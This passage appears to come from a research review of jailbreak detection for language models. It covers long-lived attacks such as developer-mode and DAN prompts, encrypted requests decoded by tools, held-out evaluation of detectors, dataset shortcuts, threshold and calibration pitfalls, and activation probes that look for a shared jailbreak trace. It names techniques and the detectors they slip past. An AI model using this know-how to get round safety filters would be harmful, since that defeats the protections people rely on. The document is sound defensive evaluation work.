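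*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) could eventually measure how long new jailbreaks last. It collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord, and tested them in many altered forms on nine commercial models. About 2% of the attempts clearly succeeded. The design includes repeating the tests after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but the paper reports only the first round.

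### Old attacks that still work

New attacks do not necessarily replace old ones. In May 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on V4-Pro every time without any changes.

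That jailbreak relies on the pretense that the model is in a developer's test mode. The idea was already more than three years old. The collection by Shen and colleagues includes a community of "developer mode" prompts that starts in February 2023, and one such prompt was the most popular on JailbreakChat that June. FAR.AI reports only one old jailbreak, so its result doesn't show how many still work, but it is another reason to keep old techniques in a test set.

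A technique can also survive after its best-known wording has stopped working. Shen and colleagues ran prompts from their 11 largest communities on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The model refused prompts that no longer worked even when the attached question was a simple sum. The team suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Slightly rewording the prompts raised the average success rate to as much as 38.8%.

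Old attacks keep working especially long on open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can add a safeguard for everyone at once, but as Struppek and colleagues point out, nobody can patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who uses a detector to protect such a model therefore still needs it to recognise old attacks. Piet and colleagues and Ming and colleagues both keep earlier examples in the training data whenever they retrain, which guards against forgetting but means the training data keeps growing.

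### When a newly named attack is new

Any measurement of how fast attacks change depends on what counts as a new attack, and a new name alone does not make an attack new. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (August 2026) reports that researchers announced "Cryptographic Context Injection", an attack that hides a request by encrypting it and has the model decrypt it with its own tools.

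This technique looks like a case of encoding, because it disguises a request so that safeguards don't recognise it. Giarrusso and colleagues already include ciphers in their encoding and obfuscation family. The difference, which may be new, is that the readable text first appears in a tool's output, whereas a model decodes a simple cipher internally. A defender might therefore have to check what tools return as well as what users write.

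A reasonable rule is to add a leaf when the existing test cases would not reveal the weakness, and to add a family only when no existing family describes how the attack works. Under this rule, the encrypted attack belongs in the existing encoding family, with its own leaf if the current tests cover only ciphers that the model reads directly.

The rule leads to a similar result for the three techniques that Sangfor treated as new in 2026. Role play belongs under impersonation, while classical Chinese and mathematical symbols fit under encoding and obfuscation. A 2025 taxonomy could therefore place all three, even though Sangfor's detector needed retraining for each.

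## Testing a detector on techniques it has not seen

To estimate how well a detector will handle techniques that attackers have not invented yet, evaluators withhold some known attacks from its training data and then test it on those. What the result shows depends on which attacks they withhold, because the detector may recognise a withheld attack only from its similarity to one that stayed in the training data.

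### Four ways to withhold attacks

The table lists the usual designs, roughly from the easiest for the detector to the hardest.

| Design | What the detector has not seen | What a good score shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual test prompts | The detector recognises attacks like its training examples | Anything about new techniques |
| One technique held out | All prompts labelled with that technique | The technique shares something detectable with the others | How the detector handles a technique with no close relatives |
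| One family held out | A whole group of related techniques | The detector doesn't need close relatives | Whether it works on prompts from another source |
| One dataset held out | Everything from one source | The detector doesn't depend on that source's style | Whether it detects new techniques, since other datasets may contain the same ones |

The order is only approximate, because withholding a technique and withholding a dataset test different things. Suppose the publisher of the crime novel trains a detector on attacks from one readers' forum. If it withholds the Morse code prompts for testing, the technique will be unfamiliar to the detector, but the prompts will still share the forum's slang and habits with the training data. If it tests on a second forum instead, the slang will be different, but both forums may be full of role play. A demanding test would use a technique and a source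 that are both absent from training.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withholds each of four attack families from training in turn and reports that its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. However, all four families aim to extract a model's hidden instructions, and the harmless test prompts come from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. The result shows that these four families have something in common, but it provides little evidence about how the detector would perform on other attacks or how often it would raise false alarms on new traffic.

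### One technique held out

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. On random splits it missed 1.7% of jailbreaks, averaged over 30 runs. They then withheld five techniques, one at a time:

| Technique withheld | Family | Jailbreaks missed |
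|---|---|---|
| Superior model (telling the model to act as a more powerful one) | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Sudo mode (claiming administrator rights) | Privilege escalation | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 4% |
| Character role play | Pretending | 4% |
| Ethical appeal (a moral argument for breaking the rules) | Ethical appeal | 8% |

The detector did worst on ethical appeal, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the technique least like the rest. They conclude that detectors are less likely to catch more distinctive techniques. That is plausible, but even the 8% miss rate on ethical appeal is low, and there are several reasons to think the test overstates the detector's performance.

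Three of the five techniques belong to one family, so each time the team withheld one of them, the other two stayed in the training data. Many jailbreaks also combine techniques, so a prompt that the team withheld for its ethical appeal may also have contained a kind of role play that the training data included.

The labels are another weakness. People labelled only a small part of the data, and classifiers trained on that part labelled the rest. These classifiers were more than 80% accurate for every label, but only ten of the hand-labelled prompts, which number at least 112, were ethical appeals. A classifier that never used that label would therefore be right at least 91% of the time. Any ethical appeals that the classifier missed would have stayed in the detector's training data, so the detector would already have seen the technique.

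Finally, the jailbreaks come from two collections of prompts from 2023 or slightly earlier, one from Shen and colleagues and the other from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. Prompts of that period share a vocabulary. Hawkins and colleagues found that "openai" and "dan" (for "Do Anything Now") were among the most common keywords in the jailbreaks, and a much simpler classifier that only weighed word frequencies missed just 4.2% of jailbreaks on random splits. A detector could therefore do well on all five techniques by recognising the wording of jailbreaks from around 2023.

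Detectors can do much worse when the attacks change more. For example, Piet and colleagues' retrained detector, which had learned only from handwritten jailbreaks, missed most attacks generated by search programs.

### One dataset held out

The most thorough test of this kind, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, hidden instructions in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and harmless prompts. Fomin merged two of the password datasets, leaving 17, then trained a detector on 16 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The detectors were probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity.

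The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC). It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With random splits, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. With each dataset withheld in turn, it was 0.912. The chance of ranking a pair the wrong way round therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, or 22-fold. Probes on three other models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Some of the loss may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained detectors, whose scales can differ, but accuracy on individual datasets fell too:

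| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the same source in training | Accuracy with the source withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset. The detector's false positive rate on the Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when they were left out of its training data. A test that withheld only attacks would not have shown this increase.

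The category of attack was a poor guide to how well the probe would do. It caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist mainly of harmful requests. Fomin found more variation within categories than between them, so a detector's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on another in the same category.

Fomin also withheld whole categories of datasets from training. Accuracy on harmful requests then fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other and training on one had helped the detector with the other. Accuracy on two jailbreak datasets only fell from 70.8% to 69.8%. This doesn't show that the detector can do without jailbreak examples, since some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in training.

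*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies the detection of cyber misuse, also concludes that changes in the data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers to handle. A newer jailbreak detector, from *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), still had a mean false positive rate of 32.6% and a mean false negative rate of 26.1% when tested on datasets other than the one it was trained on.

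### Dataset shortcuts

One likely reason for the gap is that detectors learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Suppose the publisher trains its detector on attacks from a forum and harmless messages from its customer email. Most of the emails end with "Kind regards" and no forum post does, so the detector learns to treat the phrase as a sign that a prompt is harmless. This rule works on a random split, because the test prompts come from the same two places, but it fails when an attacker ends a prompt with "Kind regards".

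A dataset shortcut is a clue that a detector can use to tell which dataset a prompt came from. Shortcuts are especially easy to learn when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, because identifying the dataset is then enough to label the prompt. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only one type. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

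To find shortcuts, Fomin used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the weight of each feature with and without each dataset:

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) ÷ (weight of j with all datasets)

If "Kind regards" had a weight of −2.0 in the full detector and −0.2 in a detector trained without the emails, its retention would be 0.1. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama 3.1 8B were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma 3 27B. On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

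Some shortcuts are hard to spot by eye. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama occurred much more often in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of them lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was removed from the training data.

Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The study shows that shortcuts are common, but it doesn't prove that they cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that it does.

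### Released detectors

Fomin ran several released detectors on the same prompts. The table shows the share of each kind of attack they caught.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | Password extraction | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
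| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Probe, with the test dataset withheld | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 6.8% |

Some of these failures are unsurprising. ProtectAI v2 is designed to detect prompt injection, so it shouldn't be expected to flag a harmful request that contains none. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, and it caught nearly all the harmful requests but missed most jailbreaks. Deepset v2 caught almost everything only because it flagged most prompts, including most of the harmless ones.

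The comparison with the probe also depends on the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a prompt. With its threshold set to match Llama Guard's false positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks, nearly twice Llama Guard's share. It caught 20.4% when matched to PromptGuard's rate of 0.4%, less than half of PromptGuard's share. The paper's introduction says that the probes outperform PromptGuard on hidden instructions at equal false positive rates, but its appendix reports 20.5% for the probe and 37.3% for PromptGuard.

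When someone else has already trained a detector, evaluators can't withhold data from it, but they can write new prompts or check its training data.

Young (2025) wrote 145 new prompts to test detectors in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard, the best of ten released detectors on public prompts, was 91.0% accurate on those prompts but only 33.8% accurate on the new ones. This large drop could have several causes. The new prompts disguise requests as business or research questions, and some are ambiguous enough that a detector could reasonably allow them. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove Qwen3Guard was trained on the public prompts.

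Young also recommends judging detectors by how little their scores drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 did best on that measure, going from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a small drop is useful only when both scores are good, because a detector that flagged prompts by tossing a coin would score about 50% on both sets and show no drop.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) checks training data for prompt injection detection, but its method would suit jailbreaks equally well. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark, BIPIA, and 2.1% of those in another, AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attack texts in the BIPIA test appeared in them, so it was a legitimate held-out test by the usual standard, but the same procedure had generated the training and test prompts.

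PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in the output of software tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not, so training on an attack as a short prompt did not help it detect the same attack in tool output. The detector that did best on tool outputs had trained on none of these attacks, but had trained on many inputs that looked like tool outputs. This suggests that covering the forms in which attacks arrive may matter as much in training data as covering every technique.

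*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a method that adjusts a model's internals to make it refuse attacks, instead of adding a detector. After training only on plain harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten jailbreaks and GCG suffixes to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. The small difference may be because the protected model already recognises much of the harm in a disguised request, whereas a separate detector has to learn to do so.

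### Whether detectors know when they are failing

A detector that was unsure about unfamiliar attacks would be less of a problem, because an operator could send doubtful cases to a person. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether detectors are unsure about such attacks. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a simple dataset of direct attacks, and kept that threshold for other datasets. The hijack column covers documents with hidden instructions that change how a model answers but don't ask for anything harmful, such as an instruction to reply in emoji.

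| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged in the jailbreak dataset | Hijacks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.6% | 1.3% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 1.0% | 16.6% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, smaller version | 8.3% | 19.6% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted as a judge | 8.1% | 8.8% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

Biswas describes the first three detectors as strong on jailbreaks, which are close to what they trained on. But both versions of PromptGuard got these results while flagging more than 16% of harmless prompts, instead of the intended 1%.

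The study's main measure is severity, the average of 1 − p over the attacks a detector missed, where p is the detector's reported probability that the input is an attack. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. Biswas concludes that these detectors miss attacks "with near-certainty".

Much of that result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack must have a p below the threshold, and the thresholds for the three released detectors were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity could not be below 0.97. Biswas points out this limit and reports that the average p for missed attacks was even lower, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Still, an operator who had people review every prompt with a p between 0.3 and 0.7 would have found none of the missed attacks.

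The usual check on a detector's confidence would not reveal the problem either. Expected calibration error groups prompts by their reported probability and compares each group's average with the share that really were attacks:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average p in group b − share of attacks in group b|

where n_b is the number of prompts in group b and N is the total. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are attacks, and a useless detector gives every prompt a p of 0.01. The true share is 0.05, so the error is only 0.04, which looks excellent. On the 50 attacks alone, the detector reports 0.01 when the right answer is 1, an error of 0.99. Real detectors can show the same pattern. The larger PromptGuard had an error of 0.062 on a set of documents with hidden scams and misinformation, but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

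The second figure doesn't really measure calibration, though. A detector that gave every prompt in the example a p of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an error of 0.95 on the attacks. Because a well-calibrated detector can miss every attack, calibration can't replace a false negative rate.

Having a second model check the detector's verdicts helps only partly. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to estimate whether a detector's verdict is right. On 13 datasets withheld from training, the best model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard ranks prompts well on held-out benchmarks but makes many of its mistakes with more than 90% confidence.

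### A good ranking and a poor detector

AUC has a similar weakness, because it averages over every possible threshold, but an operator has to choose one. Suppose a detector scores 100 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, and every attack scores higher than 94 of the harmless prompts but lower than the other six. The AUC is 0.94. If the operator allows a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flags the five highest-scoring harmless prompts and no attacks, whereas at 6% it catches all 100 attacks.

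Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this in their tests, mainly of MTK, a detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). MTK compares the model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on known harmless and harmful prompts. The researchers used real users' messages to set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. The table gives a few of the results. SAA is an attack that combines a fixed template with a suffix found by a program.

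| Attack | Model protected | AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama 3 | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| SAA | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |

On Llama 2, the detector caught 11.4% of SAA attempts when its actual false positive rate was 5.4%, and 100% when the rate was 7.6%. A small error in setting the threshold could therefore make the difference between stopping all of these attempts and stopping about a tenth of them.

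Detection was much worse at a false positive rate of 1%, which is still high for a busy service. MTK on Llama 3 had an average AUC of 0.962 across twelve kinds of attack, but the average share of attacks it caught fell from 74.2% at a 5% false positive rate to 17.4% at 1%. None of the four detectors that read internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at the 1% rate on any model.

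Setting a detector's threshold on curated instructions causes extra false alarms on real users' messages and makes detection look better than it is. At the 5% setting, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 with a threshold set on curated instructions, but 57.0% with one set on real messages. The best threshold can also vary widely between datasets. For Fomin's probe, it ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

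A detector's false positive rate can also depend on the length of the input. Some detectors read a long document in overlapping pieces and flag it if any piece looks suspicious. If each piece has a false positive rate of p and the pieces are independent, a harmless document with N pieces has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of being flagged. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that with p = 1%, a harmless 2,000-word document of 402 pieces would be flagged 98% of the time.

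Giving a detector examples of a technique it missed does not always help it detect that technique, and can make it worse at detecting others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts that MTK uses for comparison with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A team that retrains a detector for one category of its taxonomy should therefore test all the other categories again.

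### A checklist for claims about novel attacks

When a paper or a company says that its detector generalizes to novel attacks, these questions help to establish what it has tested:

1. **What exactly was new?** It could be the payload, the technique, the source or only the individual prompts. When Farzam and colleagues report results on "out-of-distribution" prompts, they mean goals that the detector had not seen.
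2. **Which relatives of the withheld technique stayed in training?** Look for techniques from the same family and for prompts that combine several techniques.
3. **Do the test prompts come from a different source?** *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) takes its held-out jailbreaks from the same collection that supplied the jailbreaks in its training dataset.
4. **Who labelled the techniques?** If a classifier did, overall accuracy says little about rare labels.
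5. **Were the harmless prompts new too?** They should resemble what real users send, including long documents if the detector will read those.
6. **Did the evaluators fix one threshold in advance?** Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own company's detector, name two common faults: tuning the threshold separately for each dataset and not disclosing it. They use a single threshold for 16 benchmarks.
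7. **How many attacks of each kind did the detector catch at a false positive rate of 1% or less?** An average or an AUC can hide a technique that the detector misses completely. The number of test prompts matters too, since 8% of 25 prompts is only two.
8. **Could the detector have trained on the benchmark?** For a released detector, look for a published list of training data or a test on prompts written after its release.
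9. **Is a small drop a drop from a good score?** A detector that was poor to begin with has little to lose.
10. **Could the attackers respond to the detector?** Fixed test prompts can't show how it would do against adaptive attackers.

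## Looking for a common trace inside the model

Detectors often do badly on held-out tests because new attacks don't look like the ones they were trained on. If very different jailbreaks all changed the protected model's internal activity in the same way, a detector could look for that change and ignore the wording. It could then catch a new technique before anyone had categorized it.

### Activations, directions and probes

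A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Researchers often look for a direction in this space that separates two groups of prompts:

direction = average activations for group A − average activations for group B

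Suppose the publisher averages its chatbot's activations over questions about the murderer, then over questions about the book's price. The difference between the two averages is a "spoiler" direction. The further a new question's activations lie along this direction, the more they resemble the chatbot's activations on spoiler questions. Researchers can also add or subtract a direction while the model is running to see whether the answer changes, a technique called steering.

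The paper compares two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The probes mentioned earlier read these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe can also capture cases where two numbers matter only in combination.

### Evidence for a shared trace

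*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) covers 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Most of its results come from the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. For each type that worked well on a model, Ball et al. recorded activations from a middle layer at the last token of each request, with and without the jailbreak. The average difference gave one direction per type.

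The directions for different jailbreak types were partly alike, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. Two control directions, one for happiness and one for an Italian translation that didn't work as a jailbreak, were much less similar to the rest, so the overlap is probably not just a general property of the models' activations.

The team then took 20 successful attacks of each type, none used to build the directions, and subtracted one direction at a time while the model answered. The table shows the average share of attacks that still worked.

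| Model | Jailbreak direction subtracted | Jailbreak direction without its harmfulness part | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A direction built from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all attacks of other types. The one built from GCG stopped every attack on the three models it was tested on, although GCG's meaningless suffixes share no wording with a role play.

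The middle column covers a test of whether jailbreaks work by weakening the model's internal signal of harm. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them, and found that successful jailbreaks weakened the signal along this direction in most of the models. When they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak directions, steering with those directions became much less effective on the Vicuna and Qwen models, but its effectiveness hardly changed on MPT. Weakening the signal of harm therefore seems to be an important shared mechanism, but not the only one.

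The amount of weakening didn't predict success either. One of the two jailbreak types that most weakened the signal worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while a role-play prompt that weakened it less worked on 97%.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) found much the same thing with different attacks in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They tested GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates on three open models. All four shifted activations away from the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. When the team held activations along that direction at their usual level for harmful requests, the attacks almost entirely stopped working.

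Steering provides only limited evidence of a common mechanism. Adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, so a strong push towards refusal might stop an attack regardless of how it works. The results in the middle column partly address this objection, because the jailbreak directions still did better than random ones without their harmfulness part. Steering also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points for Qwen, the model on which it worked best, and by 5 points or less for the others.

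Ball and colleagues left out attacks that take several turns and two that use encoding, Base64 and a simple letter-substitution cipher. Their results therefore provide little evidence about encoding, where one might most expect a different mechanism.

### Evidence for separate traces

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They count 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, so the total may include the unaltered requests.

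They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attack would succeed. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures. To test the probes on unfamiliar attack methods, they withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn. The last column gives the range of average accuracies across three kinds of probe.

| Model | Accuracy on known methods | Average accuracy on withheld methods |
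|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41–51% |

The probes often did little better than guessing on every model except Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of a prompt.

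They also used the probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. Without steering, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Steering towards refusal reduced this to 15.2% with a linear probe and 4.8% with the best nonlinear one. The nonlinear features therefore seem to affect what the models do, and a search for a single direction would miss part of them.

The accuracy figures may make transfer look worse than it is. Each withheld method had 300 test prompts, one for each request, so successes and failures were probably not balanced as they were in training. No method succeeded on more than about 14% of requests to Llama 3.2 3B. A rule that always predicted failure would then be right at least 86% of the time, well above the accuracy of any probe. A probe trained on balanced data could score badly here even if it ranked the prompts fairly well. An AUC would show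 whether the probes could no longer separate successes from failures or only needed a new threshold.

### Whether the findings conflict

Kirch and colleagues say their results challenge the idea of a shared mechanism, and they cite an earlier version of the paper by Ball and colleagues as an example of that idea, but the two studies make different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared requests with jailbroken versions of them, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed. A trace left by every jailbreak, successful or not, would show up in the comparison by Ball and colleagues but would not help a probe predict success.

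Suppose every trick readers try on the publisher's chatbot weakens its spoiler signal. A role play's success might still depend on how well the story fits the novel, while a message in Morse code might succeed only if the chatbot decodes it correctly. A probe trained to predict which role plays succeed would learn to detect how well the story fits, and would be useless for predicting which Morse code messages succeed, even though both techniques weaken the same signal.

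The similarities Ball and colleagues measured also allow for differences between techniques. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, only 36% (0.6²) of the squared length of one lies along the other.

The two findings are therefore mostly compatible. Many techniques seem to share part of their effect on the model, and steering against that part can stop them, but its size poorly predicts whether an attack will work. Neither study tested for a trace that separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, which a detector needs most.

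The prompt injection results in *BASIS* (2026) give some reason for optimism. Its probes detect whether an injection is present, and on Qwen3 8B, a probe trained on any one of six attack types perfectly ranked inputs containing the other five above clean inputs. However, all six are simple attacks that don't adapt to the defence, and one is a combined attack, so they may resemble one another more than role play and Morse code do.

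### Detectors and defences tested on unseen attacks

Several teams have built detectors or defences meant to work without examples of the attacks they will face. The table shows what three of these teams withheld.

| System | Training material | Withheld | Models | Result on withheld material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrameShield (Farzam and colleagues) | Harmful and harmless goals in many framings | Some categories of goal | 8 text models | 59–83% accuracy |
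| Learning to Detect | Harmless and openly harmful inputs with images | All 5 attacks | 3 models that read text and images | Average AUC of 0.9999, or 0.97–0.98 with other harmless inputs |
| *Steering Beyond the Support* | Simulated jailbroken activations | All 6 attack families | 3 text models | Attack success mostly below 5% |

FrameShield, from Farzam and colleagues, uses a small network to split a model's activations into one part for a prompt's goal and another for its framing. It learns what ordinary framing looks like from about 1,200 harmless prompts, then flags prompts with unusual framing. The threshold is meant to give a false positive rate of about 5%.

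Its test on unfamiliar material provides little evidence about new techniques, because the team withheld categories of goal, such as fraud, from the harmless reference prompts. GPT-4.1 had written the new framings by imitating examples, so the framings in the test resembled those in training. Even so, the version that selects its layer automatically was less accurate on five of the eight models and more accurate on three. The largest drop was from 94% to 65%, on Qwen2.5 7B.

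This is surprising for a detector that is supposed to use only the framing. It probably happens because the network doesn't fully separate the framing part from the goal part. On Qwen2.5 7B, framing explained 27% of the variation in the framing part, but the goal explained 19%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap, but this may make the detector sensitive to new goals.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a better test of new techniques. Their detector has two stages:

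1. A linear probe at each layer estimates the probability that the model treats the input as unsafe. The probes train on harmless and openly harmful inputs, with no jailbreaks.
2. A second network learns from 320 harmless inputs how these probabilities normally vary across the layers. The detector flags an input if its pattern departs too far from normal.

All five attacks in the test were new to the detector. Three manipulated the text or image to disguise the request, and two made small, computer-calculated changes to an image. Jailbreaks usually lowered the estimated probability of harm but left it above the level for harmless inputs. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal, and suggests that enough of the signal often remains for a detector to use.

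However, the nearly perfect AUC depends on the choice of harmless inputs. In the main test, these were fairly simple questions about images. With a second collection, the average AUC fell to between 0.97 and 0.98, and the lowest AUC for any attack was 0.89.

False alarms could increase more than this drop suggests. For the model LLaVA, the team suggested a threshold departure of 0.075. The harmless inputs in the main test averaged 0.010 and each attack averaged between 0.48 and 0.90, but the second harmless collection averaged 0.107. That collection's average also exceeded the threshold on the other two models, so the detector would probably flag many of its harmless questions.

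*Steering Beyond the Support*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes a defence that simulates attacks inside the model. It starts with the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and pushes them in various directions until they resemble those of a jailbroken model. It then trains a steering mechanism to move these altered activations back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. Repeating the two steps trains the mechanism on more varied simulated attacks.

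Because training used no real jailbreak prompts, all six jailbreak families in the test were new to the model. The attacks' low success rates are therefore encouraging, but the paper describes the families as "classical", so the result doesn't show how well the defence would handle the techniques of 2026. Yu, Do and colleagues use a simpler version of the idea, suppressing the refusal signal during training and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. This made three models more resistant to a range of attacks.

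Neither method classifies prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests. An operator who relied on one of them might therefore stop a new technique without noticing it, and would then have nothing to add to a taxonomy.

### Access, model size and attackers who target the trace

All of these methods need the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that developers are adapting probes to their own large commercial systems. Customers of a closed model can't see its activations. They could run the same prompts through a small open model and probe that instead, but Kirch and colleagues found that the relevant features differ between models, so the trace might not appear there.

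Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, many of them released in 2023 or 2024. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak directions were most alike in the two larger of their four main models. That may mean the trace becomes more uniform as models grow, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

A probe may also detect something other than a jailbreak. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that reads an early layer. Its AUC was 0.643 for separating harmful from harmless prompts but 0.866 for separating two collections of harmless prompts, so it was largely detecting the topic. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends choosing a probe's layer by its performance on unseen attack templates instead of its training score. It also recommends measuring detection only on attempts that produce a harmful answer,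 so that attacks that would have failed anyway don't count toward the probe's score.

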